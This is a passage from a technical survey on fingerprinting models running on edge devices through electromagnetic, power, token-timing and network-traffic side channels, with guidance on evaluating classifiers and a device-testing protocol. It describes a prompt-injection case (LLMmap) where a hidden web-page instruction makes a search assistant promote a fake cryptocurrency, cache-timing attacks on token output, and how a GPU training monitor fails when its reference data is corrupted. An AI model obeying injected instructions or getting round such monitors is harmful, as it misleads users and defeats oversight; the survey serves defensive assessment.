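Suppose the observer recovers 17 layers with a width of 2,000. The mismatch is 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of width 2,048, compared with 0.55 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Llama is clearly the best match, even though both recovered values are wrong.

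This matching is easier for language models because their layers usually have the same dimensions. If the observer estimates the width separately for each of 16 layers, the most common answer should be more reliable than any single estimate. The benefit may be small, though, because layers of the same size produce similar signals, so the observer could make the same mistake each time.

Matching can also show that a model is not on the list. If every published configuration is a poor match, the device may be running a private design, and the observer still has a description of that design. A closed-world classifier would assign the model to one of the known classes anyway. None of these studies tested how well matching would detect unlisted language models.

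Matching will often narrow the candidates only to a group of models. Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, the kiosk pair from earlier, would have the same mismatch as each other, and so would a base model, its Instruct version and most of its merged fine-tunes.

### Which results come from edge hardware

The table lists the hardware, the models and the position of the sensor in each study.

| Study | Hardware | What it ran | Sensor position |
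|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* | Jetson Nano (edge) | 15 image models | Above the chip |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU (edge) | Neural networks new to the attacker | On the chip |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 (edge) | Llama 3.2 1B | Under the board |
| Horvath and colleagues, near field | Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | A two-layer image network | On the chip |
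| Horvath and colleagues, far field | RTX 4090 (desktop) | Llama 3.2 1B | 25 and 100 cm |
| Maia and colleagues | Several GPU types (desktop) | Image and recurrent networks | Millimetres from the power cable |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 (desktop) | Two image models | 2 m |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX cards (desktop) | Image models, transformers and others | Up to 7 m |

Only the Raspberry Pi recordings combine edge hardware with a language model. Alhalawani and colleagues wanted to recover the words the model produced, so they did not test whether a classifier could identify an unknown model from its layers. Their recording clearly shows 16 layers, which is enough to rule out the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B. To rule out another 16-layer model, an observer would also need to measure how long the layers took to run.

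The Jetson Orin Nano result is some evidence that a probe works even when the GPU's clock isn't extremely slow. Horvath and colleagues ran the GPU at 920 MHz and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of their small network. However, they controlled the inputs and typically needed at least 100,000 recordings. Identifying an architecture should take far fewer recordings, because whole layers affect the signal much more than single weights do.

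Long-range identification on edge devices is still an extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues warn that edge and mobile devices are easier to approach, and mention roadside computers on lamp posts as possible targets. They report that a preliminary experiment with a parabolic antenna worked from over 10 metres, but don't give the accuracy or specify the device.

ModelSpy's range on edge devices is hard to predict. They often have slower memory, which gives the observer more time to record each layer, but they also draw much less power. A phone's chip uses about 5 watts while decoding, whereas the lowest-power card in Xiao and colleagues' test is rated at 115 watts. Lower power doesn't translate directly into weaker radio emissions, but ModelSpy may well have a much shorter range on phones and small boards.

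Other programs could also interfere more on a Jetson or a phone, because they use the same memory as the language model and so affect the same carrier.

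## Testing identification from the timing of output tokens

An observer who can time the arrival of a language model's output tokens may be able to identify the model without measuring the hardware. This is possible because the model writes one token at a time, and many applications display or send each token as soon as it is ready. The main published tests used a desktop graphics card and cloud services, so their scores are only a rough guide to phones and small boards.

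### Why the gaps differ

The gap between consecutive tokens is roughly the time the device needs for one pass through the model, which depends mainly on the size of the weights and the speed of the memory. Alhazbi and colleagues measured this gap for 16 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, using Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B.

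Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in speed. IBM's Granite 3 MoE took 7.2 milliseconds per token, longer than Mistral 7B's 6.3, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its 3 billion weights for each token. The gaps between its tokens were also the steadiest of all the models', which would help an observer recognise it.

Some models' averages were much closer together. Phi-3, Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2 3B and the 2-billion-parameter Granite all had average gaps of 4.2 to 4.4 milliseconds between tokens, while their individual gaps typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 milliseconds. An observer would need to measure many gaps, or use other timing features such as regular spikes, to tell these four apart.

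Hardware can affect the time between tokens more than the choice of model does. On the same computer's main processor, the 16 models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports the average gap for 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on four devices: 7.6 milliseconds on a laptop's RTX 4050, 42 on a hot iPhone 16 Pro, about 100 on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and 145 on a Raspberry Pi 5 with an attached NPU. The longest gap was 19 times the shortest, though the software and file formats also differed. The 16 models on the RTX 4090 differed by only a factor of 3.4.

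An observer therefore has to know which type of device is running the model. On a single device, models can generate tokens at clearly different speeds. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured three small models on a mobile device with inputs of different lengths. Qwen3-0.6B generated 78–83 tokens per second, Qwen3-1.7B 51–57 and Granite 3.3 2B 32–36.

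### Where an observer can see them

By default, Ollama accepts prompts from any program on the same machine, as Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detokenization Leaks*. Such a program can time the replies to its own prompts. It can also request a list of installed models from Ollama, so timing helps identify the model only if the owner has renamed it or blocked that request.

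Weiss and colleagues also found a way to time the tokens in someone else's replies. A model outputs each token as a number, and a routine on the main processor looks up the matching text. Programs that use the same library share one copy of this routine in memory. The attacker's program repeatedly clears part of the routine from the processor's cache and measures how long it takes to reload. A fast reload means the language model's program has just used the routine, and so has just produced a token.

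The researchers used these moments to time a second measurement, which recovered the text. They did not try to identify models, but an observer could calculate the gaps between tokens from these moments alone. The researchers tested the method on a laptop and a desktop computer using instructions specific to Intel and AMD processors, so it would need adapting and retesting on a Pi, a Jetson or a phone.

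A network observer doesn't need timing if the connection is unencrypted, because Ollama normally sends the model's name along with each piece of text. On an encrypted connection, random network delays distort individual gaps, but they largely cancel out over a whole reply, because a late packet lengthens one gap and shortens the next. If each packet holds one token, then for n tokens:

measured average gap = true average gap + (delay of last packet − delay of first packet) ÷ (n − 1)

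Random delays of up to 10 milliseconds change the average time between tokens in a 256-token reply by at most 0.04 milliseconds. On a home network, this error is smaller than the difference in average time between most of the 16 models.

### The Rhythm results

Alhazbi and colleagues tested the small models on one machine, across a local network, and over the internet from Qatar to Sweden. They also recorded ten proprietary models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Mistral, through the companies' websites. The table gives the results for each setting.

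| Setting | Models | Average gap | Identification score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine, GPU | 16 small | 2.9–9.9 ms | None given |
| Same machine, main processor | 16 small | 20–140 ms | None given |
| Local network | 16 small | 3.2–10.3 ms | None given |
| Internet | 16 small | 57–176 ms | Above 0.85 for most, 0.6–0.7 for the Phi models |
| Websites, different day | 10 proprietary | Not given | 0.85 |
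| Websites, different network | 10 proprietary | Not given | 0.74 |
| Websites, through a VPN | 10 proprietary | Not given | 0.71 |

The two settings closest to an edge device, the same machine and the local network, have no identification score. The evidence for these settings is that the models' distributions of gaps between tokens look different. Individual gaps varied by 5 to 9 milliseconds on the local network, about ten times as much as on the same machine, but the average gaps barely changed.

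Over the internet, the average gap between packets was 13 to 21 times the gap between tokens on the machine, likely because each packet carried a dozen or more tokens. Network delay alone can't explain the difference, because a constant delay doesn't change the gaps and random delays average out. Alhazbi and colleagues conclude that simple timing methods are probably impractical over the internet, and the gaps between individual packets do overlap heavily across models. But the models' average gaps stayed in roughly the same order as on the machine, with Llama 3.2 1B still the fastest and Gemma 2 9B the slowest, so averaging over long recordings might work better than they suggest.

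They instead calculated 36 features from half-second stretches of traffic and trained a neural network on them. These features include packet sizes as well as times, so the scores don't reflect timing alone. The network also appears to need about 13 seconds of traffic, which is longer than many replies last, because it takes in 128 stretches at once, each starting a tenth of a second after the previous one.

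In the last three rows of the table, the training and test conditions differ. Alhazbi and colleagues trained one classifier on traffic recorded in Qatar. Its weighted F1 score was 0.85 on traffic from another day, 0.74 on traffic recorded in Sweden and 0.71 through a VPN server in Germany. Most mistakes were between models from the same company. These models may have similar designs, but they also share the company's servers and website, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the service. None of the tests used a classifier trained on one type of hardware to identify models on another, which would be the hardest change for this method.

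### A larger test of cloud traffic

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by an eavesdropper on the connection between a user and a cloud service. They ran ten downloadable models on their own server with H100 GPUs, sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, and recorded the encrypted traffic. A random forest identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

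They then used one recording per model and prompt to find out which features mattered, and tested on prompts not in the training data. All 168 features together gave 95.7%.

| Features | Accuracy using only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts (runs of packets in one direction) | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 48.0% | 95.8% |
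| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Timing was useful by itself but added nothing to the other features. Most of the information was in the bursts, especially their size in bytes. The size of the smallest burst in a reply was almost the same every time a given model ran, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest this burst may come from fixed messages in the server software.

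One possible cause is the model's name, since many servers include it in their messages and a longer name makes a longer packet. An assessor can rule this out by giving every candidate a name of the same length before recording.

The classifier also distinguished Qwen3-14B from a version further trained on scientific reasoning. It correctly labelled 100% of the base model's traces and 96.7% of the other's. The two models have the same layers, so the gaps between their tokens should be nearly identical on the same hardware. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the difference to the answers' length and structure, which further training changes. Traffic may therefore distinguish fine-tuned variants that memory and power readings cannot. However, the fixed messages could have helped the classifier here too.

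Adding instructions around the prompts lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Doubling the number of candidate models to 20 had a smaller effect, leaving accuracy at 92.2%. The classifier always chose from a known list, and the observer knew where each conversation began and ended. The recordings also came from the user's end of a connection to a single server, so they don't show how well a classifier would transfer to another server or network.

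### What carries over to a private device

The findings on packet structure should apply to a home device that streams text to a phone or laptop, if the device uses similar server software. The observer would need to record traffic from the candidate models running on the same server software, because another program could divide the text into packets differently.

Timing may well identify models better on a private device than in the cloud. A cloud server often handles several customers' requests together, so a model's speed depends on how busy the server is. A device with one user avoids this. It is also slower, so the gaps between tokens are large compared with network delays, and each packet is more likely to hold one token. When Tummalapalli and colleagues had Qwen2.5 1.5B write the same 564-token reply 19 times on the Raspberry Pi with an NPU, the time varied by only 0.04%.

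The published classifiers would still need changes. At 145 milliseconds per token, a half-second stretch of traffic contains only three or four tokens, too few for most of the Rhythm features. An assessor should use longer stretches, or stretches that each contain a fixed number of tokens.

### What disturbs the signal

*Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that some services send each token immediately and others send tokens in batches. If every packet holds the same number of tokens, the observer can divide the gap between packets by that number to get the average time per token. If the number varies, the gaps depend on the grouping as well as on the model.

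Speculative decoding causes a more complicated problem. A small model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it disagrees with, then supplies the next token itself. The average time per token is:

(tokens drafted × drafting time per token + checking time) ÷ tokens gained

Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at 3 milliseconds each and the main model takes 20 milliseconds to check them, so each round takes 32 milliseconds. If the main model accepts all four drafts, the round produces five tokens, at 6.4 milliseconds each. If it rejects the first, the round produces only one. Predictable text therefore appears much faster than unpredictable text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used such differences to infer the topic of a conversation with more than 90% precision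 on open-source systems.

This dependence on the text is noise for someone trying to identify the model. The length of a round may be a better clue than the average gap, because it stays at 32 milliseconds however many tokens the main model accepts. *NetEcho* (2025) describes the traffic as bursts at regular intervals with brief silences between them. An observer could measure those intervals, but they would identify a combination of two models and a draft length, so the training recordings would have to include that combination.

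Network congestion and server load disturb packet timing considerably, according to *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024). On a private device, another app competing for memory bandwidth would act like server load, slowing the model while it is busy.

Heat can slow a device considerably. The iPhone lost about 40% of its top speed within three long replies, which is more than the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B in the mobile test above. The Galaxy lost about 15% over 20 replies. In *Seeing at the Edge*, a Pi running a model on its main processor began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, slowing from about 5.8 to 4.4 tokens per second, but it kept its speed with an NPU attached.

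Jetson boards seem less prone to throttling at ordinary temperatures. The one in *Seeing at the Edge* levelled off below 65°C, but *ThermE* (2026) reports that a Jetson AGX Orin running Qwen3 8B at 48°C eventually throttled, which increased both the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones. An observer can reduce the problem by training on both cool and hot devices, or by using only the first reply after a long idle period.

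### When the channel disappears

Turning off streaming hides the individual gaps between tokens, but not necessarily their average. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) consider a network observer who sees only the total response time and the length of the encrypted reply, which gives a rough token count. A 1,000-byte reply in English contains about 250 tokens at four bytes each, so if it took 5 seconds to write, the average gap was about 20 milliseconds. A 10% error in the token count produces an error of about 10% in the gap. With that error, the observer could still tell Llama 3.2 1B from Qwen2.5 1.5B on the Xiaomi 15, where the gaps were 14 and 19 milliseconds, but could not distinguish two models of nearly equal speed.

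A network observer cannot time the tokens if the reply stays on the device. Releasing tokens at a fixed rate, a defence covered later, would hide the natural gaps between them from the observer. Neither measure stops another program on the device from detecting the model's computation.

In *PAGE404*, a program sharing a server GPU estimated the number of tokens in 20 runs of Gemma 3 1B with an average error of 4.6 tokens, without access to the text. This required knowing in advance which model was running. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that when a model keeps part of its data in the computer's main memory, a program on a second GPU can detect how long the model spends generating text, because both GPUs compete for that memory. Both methods reveal the length of a reply but not the gaps between its tokens, and duration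 alone can't distinguish a slow model from a long answer.

An attacker can therefore learn almost nothing from token timing on an offline device that runs no other software and presents each reply only when it is complete. Someone in the room with such a voice assistant could still time the pause before it speaks and count the words that follow.

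## Judging whether a measured accuracy would hold in use

In published tests, the accuracy of identifying models from hardware traces and network traffic ranges from about 70% to nearly 100%. Each figure was measured on a particular set of models and machines. A device in a clinic or a shop may run a model outside that set on an untested board, and accuracy there could be much lower.

### What changes between the test and real use

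Most of these tests are closed-world, so the classifier has to assign each trace to one of the candidate models and is always wrong if the device runs a model outside that set. An open-world test also allows the label "unknown".

The simplest way to add that answer is to reject any trace for which the classifier's confidence is low, but this can fail badly. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) listened to the unencrypted scheduling messages of a 5G cell while devices on the network trained a shared model. They classified the model as convolutional, recurrent or transformer, with an F1 score of 0.930 in a closed-world test. A confidence threshold that kept about 90% of the known traces rejected only 11.1% of the unknown ones, and the classifier assigned the rest to one of the three families. The three confidence scores always add up to 1, so a trace that resembles none of the families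 can still score highly for one of them. The result may slightly overstate the problem, because the unknown traces included new model variants, some of which may have belonged to a known family.

Other methods do better. *CAPTA* (2026) identifies the language model behind an AI agent. One of its tests included 20 known models and five unknown ones.

| Target share of known traces rejected | Unknown models detected | Known models named correctly |
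|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Either result means little without the other, because moving the threshold improves one at the other's expense.

Researchers also must not use the unknown models while building the classifier. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents another method for fingerprinting language models, is a good example. It designs its rejection step on two groups of 30 models and tests it on a third. It splits the third group into 24 known and six unknown models in five different ways, and doesn't use the unknown models in the reference collection or to choose the threshold.

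Even careful open-world tests can disagree. Researchers have tried to identify which websites people visit over Tor, a network that hides its users' traffic. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) trained classifiers on traffic from Australia and tested them on traffic from Canada. The best attacks recognised most visits to sites on a chosen list, with few false alarms. In *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025), which used a different traffic dataset, only 24% to 50% of alarms were correct when visits to listed and unlisted sites were equally common. When visits to unlisted sites were five times as common, 36% of the best method's alarms were correct.

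A new member of a known family is an easier case than an entirely new model, but it still lowers accuracy. Patwari and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 99% to 87.2%.

Changing the hardware can matter more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested classifiers that detect only whether a GPU is training a model. Classifiers trained on one type of consumer GPU often scored below 50% on server GPUs. When they were trained on data from eight types of GPU, accuracy on the ninth was at least 99.4%. On a laptop GPU, this mixed training gave 100% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for training on the laptop's own recordings. Variety in the training data seems to help a lot, at least for a question with two possible answers. Identifying a model is harder, because the same model runs at a different speed on each type of device.

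Traces also change from day to day. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured this on a single GPU generating text with the same small language model. A detector trained on about four minutes of one run flagged 11% of the rest of that run as abnormal, and 29% of the recordings from other days. Small differences in procedure may explain part of the increase. For two runs that followed the same procedure two days apart, the share flagged as abnormal was 22%.

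### How much 160 traces can show

The language-model test by Chaudhuri and colleagues, Energon, shows how to check a headline figure. With 20 held-out traces for each of the eight models, there were 160 test traces, so the best result, 95%, means 152 correct answers. For an accuracy p measured on n traces, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly this far in each direction:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

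With p = 0.95 and n = 160, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 91.6% to 98.4%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 100%, runs from 90.4% to 97.4%.

The 95% accuracy was the best of five rounds, each with a different fifth of the traces held back for testing. The average across all 800 traces was 89%, with an interval of about 87% to 91%. The average is the better estimate because choosing the best round tends to select a lucky result.

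The mix of models also affects accuracy. Half the models were T5s, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would score 50%. A classifier that mistook every MarianMT trace for T5, but made no other mistakes, would score 87.5%, which is close to the actual average, despite never recognising one of the four families. Averaging recall across the four families would reveal both faults, because the first classifier would score 25% and the second 75%.

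The intervals also assume that the traces are independent, but a hundred recordings of the same program on the same card are nearly copies of one another. Recording a thousand would narrow the interval without showing how accurate the classifier would be on a second card. For testing whether the classifier can recognise a new model's family, the relevant sample size is eight models. Two of the four families contain only one model each, so holding that model back for testing would remove its family from the training data.

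### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose an observer is looking for one particular model across 10,000 devices, and 1% of them run it. The classifier detects 95% of the devices that run the target and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. It therefore finds 95 of the 100 target devices, but also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general:

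share of alarms that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of devices that run the target. If 30% of devices ran the target, 89% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Popular models are therefore much easier to identify with confidence than rare ones. An observer studying a single device can replace the base rate with other evidence, such as an advertisement naming the company whose model the product uses.

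With a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 90% of alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test, because even if n traces from other models produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. The observer would need to test about 2,800 such traces without a false alarm.

Recording a device twice helps only if the errors are independent. In that case, two alarms in a row would be right 78% of the time. But a model that closely resembles the target will probably cause a false alarm every time.

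### When a classifier learns the wrong thing

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Arp, Quiring and colleagues demonstrated this with Android malware in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). In their first dataset, the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malware from Chinese app stores. A well-known detector found 96.4% of the malware, but one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector found only 84.6%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one.

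Recording each language model under its own runtime creates the same kind of shortcut, and running every model under every runtime removes it.

A classifier can also appear to recognize a model's family when it has only learned the model's size. An assessor can test for this by leaving one size out of the training data. A classifier trained on the three smaller T5 models, for example, might label the 3-billion-parameter T5 as MADLAD-400, which is about the same size. That would suggest it had learned size. The assessor can also train a second classifier on a single number, such as peak memory or average power. If it is nearly as accurate as the full classifier, the other features add little.

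Each model tends to answer a given question at its own length, so reply length can identify the model when only a few fixed prompts are used. The test should therefore use new prompts.

Chaudhuri and colleagues cooled the GPU before each recording, but they argue that an attacker wouldn't need to because a real service runs continuously. However, they inferred a model's size from how fast the temperature rose, and a chip that has been working for hours has stopped warming up. Recordings from both cool and fully warm devices would show how much of the accuracy depends on a cold start.

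The most common mistake is probably to put nearly identical traces in both the training and test sets. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* kept all parts of each run in the same set. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, were stricter, reloading the model before each run and keeping all traces from each model in the same set. They separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier. However, all the recordings came from one GPU, and they acknowledge that other hardware remains untested.

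Test data can also leak into a classifier through its settings. Patwari and colleagues tried several recording lengths on their test traces and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy. The effect was probably small, because accuracy had levelled off by that length. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed at least partly used information that would not be available in practice.

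Some of the remaining differences are hard to remove. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared GPU programs with trusted reference traces to detect tampering. Because other programs add noise, scheduling stretches some phases, and different inputs change the pattern, it divided each program into short segments and checked each one against its own reference. For a language model, an assessor could compare prefill and single-token passes separately, so that reply length matters less.

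### A test designed for unknown workloads

In Kimpson's main experiment, the detector learned only the work that a GPU's operator had declared and flagged everything else, so it didn't need examples of every possible workload. It was meant to help inspectors enforce agreements that restrict AI training. It separates training from permitted work but does not identify models.

Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of an H200 server GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling with one 168-million-parameter language model. The detector, called an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recordings at random and gives a high score to those that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of declared-work recordings exceeded. A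 continuous monitor examined five-second stretches of current, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive stretches.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training the operator had disguised. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

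The detection results are strong, but the false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Decoding took up less than half an hour, and although the monitor raised no alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

The method depends on good reference recordings. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the first part of the reference and gets its alarm threshold from the second. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. When the first part contained only decoding and the second included idling, the unfamiliar idle recordings pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working.

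Corrupt recordings can also make a detector fail without obvious signs. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold hid the training run that most resembled declared work. The detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a routine check would not have revealed the fault. Kimpson recommends testing a monitor with known examples that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden work might.

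An assessor could use the same design to check whether a device is running a particular model. Kimpson recorded only one language model, so it is unknown how well this would work. The hidden training most similar to declared work scored 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Two language models that are both decoding probably resemble each other more than training resembles decoding, so they may be harder to tell apart.

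### A protocol for testing a device

This protocol tests whether an observer could identify the model on a device.

1. **Choose the question.** Decide which observer to consider, what they can measure and how specific an identification would matter. List about ten candidate models, including the device's own model, another of similar size and a close fine-tune. Set the pass and fail limits now.
2. **Record on two units.** Spread the recordings over at least three days. Run every model with each runtime, weight format and context setting the owner might use. Vary the prompts, reload the model between runs, and include both cool and warm starts.
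3. **Set the test data aside.** Use recordings from the second unit, made on a day that supplied no training data and with new prompts. Add traces from five models that appear nowhere in the training data.
4. **Train on the first unit only.** Choose the features and thresholds before opening the test data. Train a simple classifier on one number as well, to see which reading gives the model away.
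5. **Run the test once.** The detection rate is the share of the device's own traces that receive the correct label. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other traces that receive that label. If the classifier has learned nothing, the two rates should be about equal. Include a strict threshold chosen in step 4, because an observer may accept few detections in return for very few false alarms.

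| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control: two models that the readings should separate, on the first unit with no defences | At least 95% correct | Below 95%, in which case the set-up needs fixing before the test can count |
| The device's own model, on the second unit | The whole confidence interval for the detection rate is below twice the false-alarm rate | The whole interval is above twice the false-alarm rate |
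| The device's own model against its close fine-tune, with equal numbers of traces | The whole interval for accuracy is below 60% | The whole interval is above 60% |

The limits of 60% and twice the false-alarm rate are suggestions, and an owner with more to lose should choose stricter ones. A pass applies only to the kind of observer tested, so adaptive attackers need a separate test.

Suppose the test includes 200 traces of the device's own model and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so the limit is 20%. If the classifier detects 26 of the 200, the detection rate is 13%, with an interval of about 8% to 18%, and the device passes. If it detects 120, the interval is about 53% to 67%, and the device fails. If it detects 36, the interval is about 13% to 23%, which includes the limit, so the assessor needs to record more traces.

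## Working out what identification gives an attacker

If a device fails the test above, an observer can probably identify its model. How much that matters depends on what the observer can do next. Researchers usually mention three harms: inputs that fool the model more reliably, a copy of the product, and the recovery of private text. The evidence is strongest for the first, but it comes from image classifiers. Several attacks recover private text from language models, though some don't require identifying the model.

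### Better adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker who can't examine the target model usually crafts the input on a substitute model and hopes it works on the target too. Patwari and colleagues tested whether these inputs work better when the substitute is from the same model family as the target.

Their target was DenseNet121, an image classifier they had adapted to sort small pictures into ten categories. They used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's answer. For each set of substitutes, they divided 6,000 images equally among the models, altered each image to fool its assigned model, and then ran the target on all the altered images. The target classified about 83% of the unaltered images correctly.

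| Substitute models | Target's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNet152 | 61.0% |
| MobileNet, MobileNetV2 | 59.5% |
| VGG16, VGG19 | 51.1% |
| MobileNet, ResNet50, EfficientNet | 63.9% |
| MobileNet, VGG16, EfficientNet | 58.1% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet121, EfficientNet | 53.6% |
| ResNet152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet201 | 52.0% |
| DenseNet121, DenseNet169, DenseNet201 | 28.2% |

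The most effective wrong family, VGG, cut the target's accuracy from 83% to 51%. The right family cut it to 28%.

The right-family set includes DenseNet121, the target's own design, so an exact match might explain the result. One of the mixed sets allows a rough check because it contains DenseNet201 but not DenseNet121. If its ResNet152 and MobileNetV2 images worked about as well as images from those families did on their own, the DenseNet201 images cut accuracy to about 36% (3 × 52.0 − 61.0 − 59.5). That is much lower than 51%, so knowing the family seems to help.

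An attacker who relies on a hardware trace will sometimes get the family wrong. Patwari and colleagues' classifier put 87.2% of traces from new models in the right family. If the other 12.8% led the attacker to an average wrong family, which leaves the target 57% accurate, the overall result would be:

0.872 × 28.2% + 0.128 × 57.2% ≈ 32%

An attacker would therefore keep most of the benefit even with imperfect identification. However, the experiment had only one target, and each altered image was made using a single substitute model. An attacker who didn't know the family could craft each image to fool several families at once, but Patwari and colleagues did not test how well that works.

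Chaudhuri and colleagues attacked two of Google's vision transformers, using substitutes built from architectural details revealed by power and temperature readings. They altered images in one step (FGSM) or in many small steps (PGD). On the smaller target, 83.4% of attacks succeeded with FGSM and 94.9% with PGD. On the larger one, both methods succeeded 98.6% of the time. They didn't test a substitute with the wrong architecture for comparison, so these results don't show how much the leaked details helped. The paper also doesn't give the size of the changes, and large enough changes will fool almost any classifier.

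Neither study shows that identification makes jailbreaks more effective. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking differs from attacking an image classifier, where an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts and any wrong label counts as success. An attacker writing a jailbreak has to change text a whole token at a time and get a particular kind of reply. Refusals also come from a model's training rather than the arrangement of its layers, so knowing the family would tell an attacker little about which prompts get past them. For example, the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B have the same layers but respond very differently to a harmful request.

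Knowing the exact version is more useful, because the attacker can then download the weights and search for effective inputs in private. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) demonstrated this on a simulated web-search assistant. They identified its model, Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, from its answers to eight questions. They then used a downloaded copy to generate text that would make the model obey instructions hidden in a web page. The assistant retrieved the page and promoted a made-up cryptocurrency.

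This was a single demonstration with no generic text for comparison, although Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailored inputs did better than generic ones. Knowing the model's exact version may not be enough either. *FLIPS* points out that a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, sampling settings and quantisation, so an attack that works on a downloaded 16-bit copy may fail on a 4-bit copy with different instructions.

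### Copying a product

Chaudhuri and colleagues also built a substitute for a German-to-English translation model from the MarianMT family. They gave the substitute the six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight attention heads that an attacker could infer from the traces. They treated the width of the feed-forward blocks as unknown and tried 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which gave BERT scores of 93.50, 93.08 and 93.53.

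A BERT score measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the score reflects how closely the lists for the two texts match. A score of 93 is evidence that the substitute's translations were close to the original's. Unadjusted BERT scores are often high even for texts with little in common, so the score doesn't mean the substitute was 93% as good.

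The score also doesn't show that the leaked architecture made the copy possible, because two competent translations of the same sentence should mean roughly the same thing, whatever models produced them. A substitute with a different number of layers would have tested whether the architecture mattered, but Chaudhuri and colleagues do not report one. In their only comparison, a fourfold change in feed-forward width moved the score by less than half a point, which suggests that the architectural details mattered little.

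Anyone who wanted a copy of this model could have downloaded it. When a model is private, its architecture is usually the easiest part to replace, because a competitor can start from a published design. Training data and computing time cost far more, and an attacker can't get either from a hardware trace. Even a system like ModelSpy, which can reconstruct an unknown network's layers, does not recover the weights. For a private fine-tune, identification might reveal which public model to start from, but the attacker would still need the private data or a large collection of the product's answers.

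Patwari and colleagues mention that an attacker who knows a model's architecture could also use it to check whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct private data from the model. Either attack would matter to a clinic that had trained a model on patient notes, but the study tested neither.

### Recovering private text

A clinic would probably worry more about leaked conversations than about a leaked model name. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered information about outputs and prompts from the magnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B. They asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". For each word, they recorded the final scoring step 2,415 times and used 70% of the recordings for training.

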